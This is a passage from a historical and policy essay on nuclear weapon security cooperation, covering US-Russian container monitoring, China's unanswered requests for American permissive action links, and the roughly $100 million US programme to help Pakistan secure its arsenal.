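VNIIA and Sandia together set up and tested AMIS, a system designed by Russian weapons institutes and commercial companies. Sandia was developing a similar system, T-1, at the same time. The two laboratories exchanged systems for testing, and Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker that the results proved that both systems worked and did similar jobs. These tests could not show how reliably either system would detect an intruder at a real depot.

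A Russian-designed system also reduced a risk for the Russian military. A foreign electronic device sending regular messages from a warhead container might also secretly send other information, such as where the warhead is and when it moves. The Russians had feared the same from the inventory software.

AMIS moved from the laboratory to the military under TOBOS, whose Russian name means roughly "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". The 12th Main Directorate offered a defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg, and its specialists tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, trucks and trains. As far as Sviridov knew, no other project under the agreement actively involved both countries' weapons laboratories and military agencies.

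The engineers did not discuss what was inside the container. The project did not require them to discuss a warhead's design, locks or use codes, and they could cite the words "external means" as a good reason to refuse if anyone asked.

After the project ended, the Russian defence ministry introduced some of the tested technology at its own facilities. This is better evidence of the technology's value than the participants' praise, because the ministry was by then making its own decisions. Sviridov does not say how many sites received the equipment or whether it ever detected anything.

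### How near this came to sharing PALs

A TOBOS monitor could alert a commander that someone had opened a container without permission, but it could not stop that person from arming the warhead, which a PAL might do. The monitor serves one of the purposes of a use-control system, because an early alarm may let guards recover a weapon before anyone can use it. But it works from outside the warhead and does not make the warhead any safer once it is out of its container.

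The cooperation, then, stopped just short of PALs. The United States compared procedures with Russia and gave it ideas and some finished equipment, all concerning the outside of the weapon. None of Hecker's contributors describes either country handing over a lock or a lock design, or even commenting on the other's locks. Later exchanges under the agreement covered insider threats, but the contributors do not mention PALs when describing them.

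The engineers best placed to compare locks worked at Sandia, which had developed the American ones, and at VNIIA, its Russian counterpart. They visited each other's laboratories for ten years but talked about containers rather than locks. They had little need to discuss locks, because Russia already had its own, at least on its missiles. Sharing a PAL from Sandia would have exposed secrets on both sides to address a problem that Moscow thought it had solved.

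### Reluctance, money and the end of the work

The Russian military remained more cautious than the scientists. Vladimir Rogachev, who signed the first contract under the agreement at Sarov, recalled that some Russian agencies had balked at it. The 12th Main Directorate relaxed gradually as years passed without an American betrayal, and in 2001 its chief reported that President Vladimir Putin personally supported the inventory programme. Even then, the directorate accepted equipment much more readily than visitors.

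From the mid-1990s, some members of the US Congress raised a different objection, that aid for Russian security freed Russian money for new missiles. The Pentagon had already lost $218 million of the first $400 million in aid because it did not commit the funds in time. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that aid to the former Soviet states was a tiny fraction of the donors' defence spending, but that does not address whether the aid helped Russia buy missiles.

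The complaint holds only if Russia would otherwise have paid for the same protection. In the early 1990s it probably would not have, since its weapons institutes were short of money and sites without American fences would often have kept their old ones. The complaint became stronger in the 2000s, when Russia had ample oil revenue and the United States was still paying for the inventory system. But even if Russia would have bought the whole system itself, the aid freed at most about $115 million over more than a decade, a small sum for a missile programme.

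A more direct danger was that American equipment might help Russia run the forces aimed at the United States. Before the inventory system spread to missile bases, the Pentagon required assurances that the system would cover only warheads in storage. The Pentagon had to take Russia's word for this, supported by years of dealing with the same officers.

The warhead exchange declined for less dramatic reasons. When the two governments renewed it in 2000, they added cooperation on dismantlement in deliberately vague terms. By 2001, according to SIPRI, the exchange had become the framework for a laboratory programme on transparency, meaning ways for one country to check that the other was dismantling warheads. This work was useful for arms control, but it brought the engineers closer to the warhead and made Russian authorities more nervous. Greg Mann, who had worked on TOBOS, said the Americans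 "took our eye off the ball", and several Sandia veterans told Hecker that the programme had lost its focus on safety and security.

In 2003 Russian officials told Voznyuk's institute to sign no more contracts, and in 2005 the agreement expired. Americans have tended to blame tighter Russian security, while some Russians blame American demands about liability. Both explanations have some support. The United States proposed new documents on liability and intellectual property in 2006, and no new contracts could begin during the long talks that followed. The laboratories finished their remaining work by 2009.

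Nunn-Lugar lasted longer, but its main agreement with Russia expired in 2013. The narrower arrangement that replaced it excluded the defence ministry, and therefore the warhead sites. The United States and Russia also signed an agreement on nuclear research that year, but relations collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Russia ended most of the remaining security cooperation at the end of that year and suspended the research agreement in 2016.

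As of December 2026, the United States and Russia have no publicly known joint work on warhead security. New START, the last treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February. Their remaining contact is mostly for emergencies. The 1971 agreement on accidents has no end date, the hot line still exists, and a 1988 agreement provides for advance notice of long-range missile launches.

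A former Pentagon official writing for the Stimson Center proposed that the United States and Russia resume talks on warhead inventories, partly because each side's specialists already understood how the other's system worked. Those specialists last met under the Nunn-Lugar agreement in 2013.

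## China's requests for lock technology, 1982 to 2026

Chinese weapons scientists repeatedly asked for American lock technology between 1982 and 1999, but the United States never agreed to help. Soviet officials, by contrast, had shown no interest in it around 1971. The evidence of China's requests comes mainly from the American scientists who carried them home. The fullest account is *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997. Hecker argues that working with China's weapons scientists was the right policy and that Washington should not have abandoned it. He took part in much of what he describes, so his account is not neutral.

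### What Agnew brought back from Lop Nur

Harold Agnew, the first American to receive a Chinese request, had helped introduce the locks in the United States. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he recalled that around 1960 he and a few others wrote to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and demonstrated a lock at a hearing. He later directed Los Alamos and left in 1979 to run General Atomics, a nuclear technology company.

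In January 1979, at a banquet in Washington, a visiting Chinese physicist, K. C. Wang, asked Agnew what his interests were. Agnew said "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first atomic bomb. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, then invited Agnew to China. Few people knew that Yang also had close ties to the weapons programme. Agnew gave a talk at Fudan in 1980 and agreed to return only if he could see Lop Nur, the nuclear test site in China's northwest. Yang arranged the trip for 1982, and Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the site.

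He went as a private citizen, walked through the test tunnels, watched the drilling and took home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. The rock was useful because the tremor from an underground explosion depends partly on the surrounding rock. Yanliang Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal* in 2026, says that what American visitors learned about the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely.

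Agnew's hosts asked him many questions about American weapons, and by his own account he told them very little. They also asked for American help with permissive action links. He took the request to Washington, where Department of Energy officials turned it down, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

### Why the treaty was a poor reason

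The Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on assistance does not cover China. China's 1964 test makes it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, although it did not join until March 1992. A lock also would not have given China control of any weapon it did not already control.

Officials could have made a better argument from China's exports, though Agnew did not report hearing it. At the time, China was supplying nuclear technology to countries outside international inspection, and it was later slow to change its export policy under American pressure. If China had passed an American lock to Pakistan, the United States might have indirectly helped a non-nuclear-weapon state. Washington could have addressed this risk by making China promise not to pass the lock on.

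The Atomic Energy Act was a more serious obstacle. China had no agreement for cooperation with the United States, and a President would have struggled to describe it as a partner in mutual defence, even though the two countries ran joint listening posts on the Soviet border. Without such an agreement, officials could not give China the design of a modern PAL. They could still have given it a general talk like the one John McNaughton gave for the Soviets' benefit in 1962.

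The department may have given other reasons, and Agnew may have remembered the weakest. He was speaking more than twenty years later, and in the same interview he called treaties "nonsense" and said that second-rate officials made careers out of them. If he remembered correctly, the department either misread the treaty or used it as a convenient reason to end the conversation.

### Requests after Tiananmen

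In the spring of 1989 protesters filled Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and in June the army cleared the city centre by force, killing many people. Some officers had resisted, including Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, who refused to lead his troops into the city.

The government found other units to do the job, but a divided army is dangerous if it has nuclear weapons. Two commanders may each claim to be acting for the real government, and the guards at a weapons depot may not know which to obey. A lock can keep whoever seizes the depot from using the weapons at once if someone else has the codes, though it can't settle who the real government is.

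Danny Stillman ran the Los Alamos division that analysed foreign nuclear programmes for American intelligence agencies. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001), a *Washington Post* article based partly on interviews with Stillman, reports that he made nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999. "Every trip, they asked for that," Stillman said of the locks. Chinese scientists told him they wanted them because splits in their military during the crisis had shown the danger of someone taking unauthorized control of a weapon.

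In return, according to Hecker, the Chinese let Stillman and four other Americans visit Lop Nur in June 1990, along with several laboratories of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The hosts knew that three of the five worked in intelligence. Stillman called his method "ASKINT", for "just ask them", and he eventually collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists at Chinese weapons facilities.

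The Chinese asked him for older PAL technology, which they said would make their bombs safer without putting American ones at risk. Asking for older technology was a sensible way to limit the information risk, since Chinese engineers could have copied an early lock without giving Americans access to the warhead.

The earliest American locks were poorly suited to the Chinese problem. The Chinese said they feared a rebellious unit, but Kennedy's advisers had expected the locks to stop a lone madman and only to deter a military unit that held the weapon in a crisis. A later model that locked up after several wrong codes would have been more useful. Coll does not say which models the Chinese had in mind.

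China may have had other motives for the requests too. It was trying to repair relations with the United States after Tiananmen, and nuclear safety was a good subject for talks because both countries were concerned about it. Stillman also said that the Chinese tried to learn secrets from him and other visitors. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, told Coll that such exchanges always expose secrets because American scientists cannot take part without "showing your hand". Long technical conversations do carry that risk, but asking for obsolete locks would have been a poor way to spy on modern warheads. Kurt Campbell, who worked at the Pentagon under President Clinton, believed that the Chinese interest in control was genuine.

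### Washington's indecision in 1994

In February 1994 Yang Fujia brought a delegation to Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories. It included General Qian Shaojun, a senior official in the military's weapons-development organization, and Hu Side, who soon became head of the weapons academy. The visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site because Americans had seen Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

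Hecker had seen how badly the Soviet collapse had weakened Russian nuclear security, and he went to China in March to find out whether it had similar problems. At a civilian institute in Beijing, he found "lax or non-existent" safety and security practices, but these came from isolation and inexperience rather than political collapse.

He and his Los Alamos colleagues then wrote a paper, which he presented in Washington in June to Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy. They judged that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended heavily on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not seem to have one-point safety, a design standard under which an accident that sets off the explosive at any single point will not produce a significant nuclear explosion. Tiananmen had given the government reason to doubt that the people handling the warheads would always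 follow the rules.

That October Hecker took four colleagues to the academy's main site at Mianyang, in Sichuan. His hosts listed eight subjects on which the two laboratories might work together, including lasers, shock waves and protecting nuclear materials. Weapon safety was not on the list, but Hecker reported to Curtis that the Chinese had shown particular interest in it. Yang had advised him that he could deal with the academy as a scientist but would have to approach the military as an official, with "no mixing". The academy's scientists could agree to work on lasers themselves, but they may have thought that locks for Chinese warheads were a matter for the two governments.

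Campbell remembered "a big debate" within the American government over how far to go in helping China with PALs. Coll reports that the United States finally declined, but he does not say who decided or when. He does not mention the treaty in his account of this second refusal.

Officials excluded the locks from the subjects for lab-to-lab cooperation, the direct technical work between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Robert Einhorn of the State Department approved such work in July 1994, and the department limited it at first to non-proliferation and the safeguarding of nuclear materials. The laboratories needed approval for their contacts from a group representing the State, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the arms control agency.

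The opposite had happened with Russia, where Sandia had spent its own money and arranged meetings before Washington replied. Hecker appealed to senior officials for similar freedom. Curtis supported him, but most others in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

Hecker calls the bureaucracy "stifling", but Washington had reasons to treat China and Russia differently. American and Russian weapons scientists had worked as peers. China had conducted only about 45 nuclear tests to the United States' more than 1,000, so its scientists had more to learn from any conversation about warheads. China also had no emergency like the one in Russia, where warheads were returning by train from newly independent countries. These are good reasons to supervise discussions of warhead design, but much weaker reasons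 to refuse to share an obsolete lock.

### What the laboratories delivered

American laboratories had been training Chinese specialists in safeguards since 1984, the year China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency. By July 1994 five Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to set up materials accounting at China's first two nuclear power plants.

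The new programme built on this. A Chinese steering group began meeting its American counterpart in 1995, workshops started in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. The main subject was the protection, control and accounting of nuclear materials. To account for plutonium or uranium, staff measure the amount in a store, often by its radiation so that they need not open the containers, and record everything that enters or leaves. Later they measure again. If the store holds less than the recorded amount, and the gap is too large to be measurement error, they look for a theft or a mistake.

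In June 1998 the two sides spent a week at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, showing Chinese officials how these measures could work as one system. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, call it the programme's first substantive joint project. The demonstration took place at a civilian site and dealt with material that could go into a bomb, not with finished weapons, so it did not address the danger the Chinese had described to Stillman.

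The American scientists hoped that success with nuclear materials would lead to more sensitive subjects, such as weapon safety. Washington's supervision made this harder, probably unintentionally. The Department of Energy brought in its other laboratories, China brought in its civilian institutes, and the weapons scientists on the two sides, who would have had to discuss locks, gradually lost touch.

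### The Cox report

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October the committee also began investigating suspected spying at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, a warhead carried by American submarines, and some information on six other warheads.

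In its report, published in May 1999, the committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons. It also said that Chinese penetration of the laboratories "almost certainly continues today" (quoted in *The China Problem*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). According to Brandt and Hecker, it accused China of using the lab-to-lab programme to gather intelligence.

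By then newspapers had been covering the story heavily for months. In March the government had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist suspected of spying for China. Prosecutors later had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were more serious than the charge suggested, but says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

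The Chinese government denied all accusations of theft. It invited reporters to watch a man in Beijing download technical details of advanced American warheads from an American website (Laris 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). The demonstration showed that some of the information was public, as Agnew also believed, but it could not show that China had stolen nothing.

Hecker summarizes the findings of a panel of experts under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the Director of Central Intelligence in April 1999. The panel concluded that China had obtained classified American information by espionage, including at least basic design information on several modern warheads, and that this had probably sped up its work. But China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and none of its deployed weapons showed the benefit.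 The panel also asked for a separate assessment of the contacts between laboratories, because they might be valuable for safety, command and control, and non-proliferation.

Scholars at Stanford University criticized the Cox report more harshly. They complained that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from published sources, and found that some "important and relevant facts are wrong".

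The espionage was probably real, but little evidence connects it with the lab-to-lab programme. The informant came forward in 1995, before the programme's first workshop in 1996, so the workshops cannot have been the source of what he revealed. Earlier visits could have been, but they had also given American intelligence its best view of the Chinese programme, and the committee's critics could reasonably ask which side had learned more.

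In 1999, despite these distinctions, Congress and American government agencies strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

### General Qian's two conditions

Hu Side told Hecker in January 2004 that he wanted to resume cooperation. Relations between the two governments had improved, and Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons complex, had already sent a letter proposing it. But General Qian, who now oversaw China's weapons research, wanted the letter to say that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

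Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to call the cooperation "legal" but not "mutually beneficial", because the Cox report had persuaded officials that only China had benefited. After several attempts in 2005 and 2006, he told Hecker that the Chinese would have to get over it.

Qian's demand was partly personal. Chinese media had spread the accusations of theft, and much of the Chinese public believed them. The scientists who had built China's bombs and missiles found that even relatives and friends thought they had copied the Americans. A letter calling the cooperation beneficial to both sides would have helped restore their reputations.

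The phrase was also true. Americans had walked through the tunnels at Lop Nur and met the leading Chinese designers. Jay Keyworth, who had been President Reagan's science adviser, called Stillman's work "extraordinarily successful for the United States". But much of the benefit was intelligence, and an American official could hardly mention that in a friendly letter to a Chinese general. The Obama administration did not write the letter either, though Obama had said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges.

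Accepting the conditions might not have revived the discussion of locks. Hu told Hecker in 2004 that only about 100 of the academy's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear materials and related subjects, and that the academy was much more interested in basic science. Both men expected government officials to control any new programme closely, as they had the last one.

Civilian cooperation recovered instead. The United States and China improved the protection of radioactive materials at 11 facilities before the 2008 Beijing Olympics and built a nuclear security training centre outside the city, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes that this work improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons academy could learn from the civilian institutes. A safer conclusion, which he also states in the same account, is that Americans are not sure how much the military adopted,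 because they lost direct contact after the Cox report.

### Whether Russia supplied the locks

Hecker and his colleagues suggested in their 1994 paper for Curtis that China might already have received Russian help with PALs. Coll states more firmly that China had turned to Russia for PAL technology by the mid-1990s.

Russian scientists had the opportunity to help China with lock technology. Russia and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in December 1992. The following May, a team from the Russian weapons institute at Snezhinsk carried out experiments at Mianyang, and in July the head of the Chinese academy visited Russia at the invitation of Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister. Russia had its own locks, and its weapons institutes badly needed money. In 2020 the academy wrote to its Russian partners about their long cooperation and friendship.

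The evidence that Russia supplied locks is thin. Hecker's paper offered an opinion, and Coll does not name his source. Both claims may go back to the same small group at Los Alamos, where Stillman worked until 1993. Hecker describes a later review of published Russian sources, which found that the cooperation was mainly about the science behind nuclear weapons rather than safety and security. Published sources might well omit something as sensitive as a lock. But if the Chinese asked Stillman for PALs on every trip, they were still asking in the late 1990s, which suggests that Russia had not given them all they wanted.

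If Russia did help, China got its locks despite the American refusal, and the United States lost the chance to learn how China controlled its weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also binds Russia, so Russian officials would have had to decide that it allowed them to help.

### Chinese locks today

Public evidence does not show whether Chinese warheads now have coded locks, or what kind. China could certainly build them. In its last nuclear test, in July 1996, it reportedly demonstrated an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, a safety improvement it made without American help. According to Brandt and Hecker, Stanford's later work with Chinese experts was based on the premise that China could already build any technical system it considered essential. An old American lock would therefore be worth much less to China than in 1990.

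Control has become more important, however. Analysts generally believe that for decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which made a lock less urgent. Its arsenal has now grown to perhaps 600 warheads, and Hecker describes a larger, more varied missile force that is becoming readier to fire. Separate storage is impossible for a submarine on patrol with armed missiles. Pan argues that the United States is safer when Beijing has full control of its arsenal, and this argument is stronger for weapons that crews could fire quickly.

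Sharing lock technology with China is difficult to discuss in American politics. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting research partnerships feed China's military, and Hecker sees similarities to the Cox report. Official talks on nuclear security have lapsed, but unofficial ones continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, met Chinese experts at the training centre that the United States and China had built.

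According to Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, the participants agreed that humans must remain involved wherever nuclear facilities use AI, and that armed forces should never attack such facilities. They also discussed the security of small reactors and a 2027 conference on the treaty that protects nuclear material. NTI's summary of the meeting does not mention the control of nuclear weapons.

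## Pakistan: the locks withheld and the help given, 1998 to 2026

India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with six tests about two weeks later. American officials considered Pakistan a harder case than China because it did not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its politics were unstable. After September 2001, they also feared that terrorists would steal a Pakistani weapon or that a sympathetic insider would hand one over. The Bush administration spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal but decided not to share PALs, and Pakistan did not want American locks in its warheads.

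### From the tests to the attacks of September 2001

The Clinton administration debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan right after the tests, according to *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007), the *New York Times* article that gives the fullest account of these debates. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that sharing them would be illegal. The administration also still hoped to persuade Pakistan to give up its weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan* (2005) quotes Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state, as writing that the United States could not concede "even by implication" that the tests had made India and Pakistan nuclear-weapon states. Giving Pakistan locks would have looked like such a concession.

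Pakistani leaders also saw securing their nuclear weapons as a way to keep them. Sanger (2009) explains in *Nuclear-armed Jihadis* that they expected more Western pressure to disarm if Pakistan seemed to have a few bombs and no system for securing them. They gave the job of securing the arsenal to Khalid Kidwai, an army general who became head of the new Strategic Plans Division. Sanger writes that Kidwai had to learn from the Americans "without teaching his teachers how to neutralize Pakistan's arsenal".

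In October 1999 the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew the elected government. In *No PALs For Paks*, the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis (2007) recalls an op-ed from that year which argued that the coup showed why Washington should declassify basic information about PALs. The coup was a weak example, because the army already had the weapons and would presumably have held any codes too. A lock would have mattered more if the army had split, as Chinese scientists said they feared theirs might after Tiananmen.

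Some cooperation may have started before the attacks of 2001. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, cited a former Energy Department official who said that Pakistan had already asked for help with physical security. Grotto and Hammer write in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan* (2009) that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000 to help Pakistan create secure codes for its arsenal. They relied on press reports about a classified subject, and their claim is hard to reconcile with the 1998 legal ruling. If the claim is true, Americans were discussing use control with Pakistan while sanctions for the tests and the coup were still in force.

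In August 2001 a retired Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, and a colleague met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. Mahmood had designed one of Pakistan's plutonium reactors and told friends that the country's bomb belonged to all Muslims. His religious views had alarmed his colleagues, and the programme had forced him to retire in 1999. Kidwai later told Sanger that "nothing went anywhere", but American officials learned of the meeting just after al-Qaeda had killed almost 3,000 people. A PAL would not have helped with Mahmood, since it locks a finished weapon and cannot stop a scientist from sharing what he knows.

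Pakistan reportedly began moving nuclear weapon components to secret new sites within two days of the September 11 attacks. Kerr and Nikitin (2008), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, put the number of new sites at six or more, while Pakistan's embassy in Washington denied that anything had moved. Kerr and Nikitin also report that Musharraf cited protecting the weapons as one reason for joining the American campaign against the Taliban, and that his government was unsure whether the United States would attack the weapons if he refused. Pakistan was therefore hiding them partly from the United States, which soon offered to help protect them.

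### The decision on PALs

The Bush administration began debating PALs just before Secretary of State Colin Powell visited Islamabad in mid-October 2001. It publicly denied holding any nuclear security talks, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001). By the end of the month, Powell was openly offering technical help. When reporters asked Foreign Minister Abdul Sattar whether Pakistan would accept an invitation to see how Americans did things, he reportedly answered, "Who would refuse?" But Wagner's *U.S. Offers Nuclear Security Assistance to Pakistan* quotes another Pakistani official as saying that Islamabad had turned down American help in protecting the nuclear sites themselves.

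Many of the U.S. government's nuclear experts wanted to offer Pakistan PALs. They considered its arsenal one of the most vulnerable in the world to terrorist groups, and the United States was about to invade neighboring Afghanistan. A senior official told Sanger and Broad that many people expected the Taliban to go looking for the weapons. Guards and fences might not stop a group with accomplices inside the depot, but a good lock could still keep the thieves from using the weapons they stole.

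A legal analysis found that helping Pakistan's weapons programme would violate both international and American law, even if the United States supplied only protective gear. The administration then supplied a good deal of such gear anyway. *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2007) describes the rule that officials seem to have followed. They could often share equipment that has some use apart from nuclear weapons, such as a fence or a radiation detector, but not equipment that has no other use. A PAL has no other use, so the rule, though easy to apply, excludes the one device designed to protect people after a theft.

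Officials disagreed about how far the law restricted sharing. The State Department's lawyers held that the treaty barred it because it could encourage Pakistan to build more weapons, but the scientists who favoured sharing disagreed. George Bunn, who had helped draft the treaty as an American government lawyer, told the Columbia Journalism Review that it was unclear whether the treaty allowed such help, but he was fairly confident that other American laws and international agreements would forbid it. Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, thought the legal restrictions looked daunting but noted that determined administrations had got around them, as Nixon's did with France.

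According to the journalist Steve Coll, some Bush administration officials also worried that bending the treaty for Pakistan, which had refused to sign it, would weaken their case that Iran was breaking it. This worry was sensible, and it would have applied even if the lawyers had found a way to allow PALs, because a generous reading for Pakistan would have made it harder for Washington to hold Iran to the treaty's text.

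In 2002 Congress made it American policy to work with India and Pakistan on "modern, effective systems" to protect nuclear devices from theft and unauthorized use, with a target date of September 2003. But it required any help to be consistent with the treaty, so the decision still lay with the same lawyers.

Some officials also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from PALs. This argument became easier to make in early 2004, when the world learned that A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's bomb programme, had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, including a bomb design to Libya. A modern lock design given to Pakistan might have been passed on in the same way, along with some information about American warheads. An obsolete lock of the kind the Chinese had asked for would have been much less dangerous to share.

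### What Pakistan was willing to accept

Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock would contain a hidden "kill switch" that would let Washington disable their weapons. Sanger wrote that they "would have undoubtedly been right" but offered no evidence. The suspicion alone was enough reason to refuse, because a country whose main fear is losing a war with India cannot take even a small chance that a third country will be able to switch off its weapons. Pakistan also had little reason to trust the United States, which had cut off aid in 1990 over the Pakistani bomb, and Pakistani newspapers regularly discussed American plans to seize the arsenal.

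Lewis suspected that Pakistani officials also had the more ordinary concern that any useful conversation would require them to describe their weapons. French experts had disclosed a lot about their designs to get American comments, and Pakistan was unlikely to send its designers to do the same.

Feroz Khan, a retired brigadier who had directed arms control in the Strategic Plans Division and is unrelated to A. Q. Khan and his smuggling network, confirms this. He says the Americans asked for broad weapon designs, while Pakistan wanted only the concept. In *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* (2009), he writes that a recipient would have to share details of its weapon design for a PAL transfer to work, and that "no country shares such secrets". The Strategic Plans Division examined Powell's offer, accepted training, and declined any technology it thought intrusive.

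The American request was probably sincere, since an engineer needs to know something about a warhead to fit a modern lock to it. But it would have looked like a trick to an officer who already suspected the Americans of wanting to find and disable his weapons. The legal decision may therefore have changed very little. Even if the lawyers had approved PALs, Pakistan would almost certainly have refused the devices and asked for a general explanation of how such locks work, much of which was already public.

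### Whether Americans discussed locks anyway

NBC News reported in February 2004 that American money was helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes" for its weapons. Robert Windrem, who produced that report, wrote in November 2007, shortly before the *Times* article appeared, that the United States had secretly provided technology and training in 2003 so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that several American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions of the mechanics and logic of the locks, and that a former senior CIA official had confirmed the help.

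Sanger and Broad reported that the administration had decided it could not share the system, and Lewis took this to settle the question. But their article also says that the United States has shared "ideas — but not technologies" about such safeguards, though it does not name every country involved. The Stimson Center says the aid to Pakistan included "technical measures to prevent unauthorized or accidental use". Pakistan denies receiving PALs and says it developed its own locks without outside help.

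Both reports could be accurate if American experts explained the principles of coded locks but provided no devices or drawings. That would match what Feroz Khan says Pakistan wanted. Both governments would also have had a reason to keep quiet, because Washington had a legal opinion against helping and Islamabad did not want to appear dependent on Americans. The evidence for such talks comes from anonymous officials, so they are plausible but not established. No public evidence shows that Pakistan received an American lock or the design of one.

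### What the $100 million bought

The Energy and State departments designed the aid programme, drawing on their experience in Russia, and the money came from secret parts of the federal budget. By late 2007 the administration had spent almost $100 million in six years. That was about 1% of known American aid to Pakistan in the period, and slightly less than the Pentagon spent on Russia's computerized warhead inventory alone. The published accounts list:

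- helicopters and night-vision goggles;
- fencing, surveillance systems, intrusion detectors and identification systems for nuclear sites;
- equipment for detecting nuclear material, keeping account of it and tracking it if it left a secure area;
- training for about 200 Pakistanis, mostly by Sandia, who then trained others at home;
- a model for screening the people who work with nuclear weapons; and
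- money for a nuclear security training centre in Pakistan, which was due to open in 2007 and was still not operating in 2010.

Lewis points out that the United States openly gave Pakistan some helicopters and goggles, which the $100 million total may or may not include.

American officials could not check how Pakistan used most of this. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," a former official told Sanger and Broad. The Strategic Plans Division received the equipment, and Washington did not know where it went next. Pakistan would not reveal where its weapons were or how much new bomb fuel it was making, so it refused to let American auditors see how it was spending the money. Kidwai sent progress reports instead.

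The two governments disagreed about what the equipment was for. American officials said that it protected warheads and laboratories. Pakistan's Foreign Office replied, in Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007), that the cooperation consisted mainly of "rudimentary training", along with basic equipment for catching smugglers at ports and other exits. Feroz Khan likewise thought Pakistan was unlikely to accept foreign sensors at any sensitive site. Pakistani officials had political reasons to play down American help, but an American official who had never seen the fences in place had little basis for contradicting them.

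The training is easier to believe in, because the Americans gave much of it themselves and its effects are visible from outside. Pakistan set up separate screening programmes for military and civilian staff, with regular reviews of their security clearances. Kidwai told Sanger that his staff monitored employees' bank accounts, foreign trips and contacts with extremists. About 70,000 people worked in the nuclear complex, some 2,000 of them with what he called "critical knowledge". Graham Allison, a Harvard nuclear expert who had attended intelligence briefings on the subject, said the arsenal's security was "a lot better than it was".

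However, Lewis warned that the help could backfire. If Pakistani officers came to believe that working with Americans had revealed where their weapons were, they might take them out of storage early in a crisis to keep them from being seized or bombed. They might even keep a few assembled, unrecorded weapons at all times. The danger here is that the help would make Pakistan more afraid, whereas critics of locks usually worry that they could make a government too confident in its weapons. Lewis therefore advised Washington to respect Pakistan's limits, and saw no need to offer detailed PAL designs.

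The *New York Times* had known the details of the programme for more than three years when it published them on 18 November 2007. The Bush administration had asked the paper to wait, arguing that early disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons, and the editors agreed. They reconsidered as Musharraf's hold on power weakened, and the White House then withdrew its request.

The Columbia Journalism Review found the long delay hard to justify, since NBC had reported the main point in 2004 and Coll had described the legal debate in *The New Yorker* in 2006. The administration's concern was reasonable at the start, because Musharraf faced violent anti-American opposition and might have ended the programme to protect himself. But publication seems to have done little damage. Pakistan complained, but the contacts continued. By 2012, senior American officials were trying to meet Kidwai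 and his staff discreetly about every three months, according to a passage from a later book by Sanger that Zenko quotes in *You Might Have Missed David Sanger's Revelations*.

### Agnew's complaint and the idea of an open design

Harold Agnew, who had carried China's request for locks to Washington in 1982, was still arguing for sharing them at the age of 86. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told the *Times* in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. Lawyers objected that the technology was classified, which he called "nonsense". Iran was an odd choice because it had no nuclear weapons, and promising it help in advance would have supported the charge that such help rewards proliferation. His argument was much stronger for Pakistan, which had perhaps 60 warheads by then. But he did not address the possibility that a new nuclear-armed state might refuse the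 offer.

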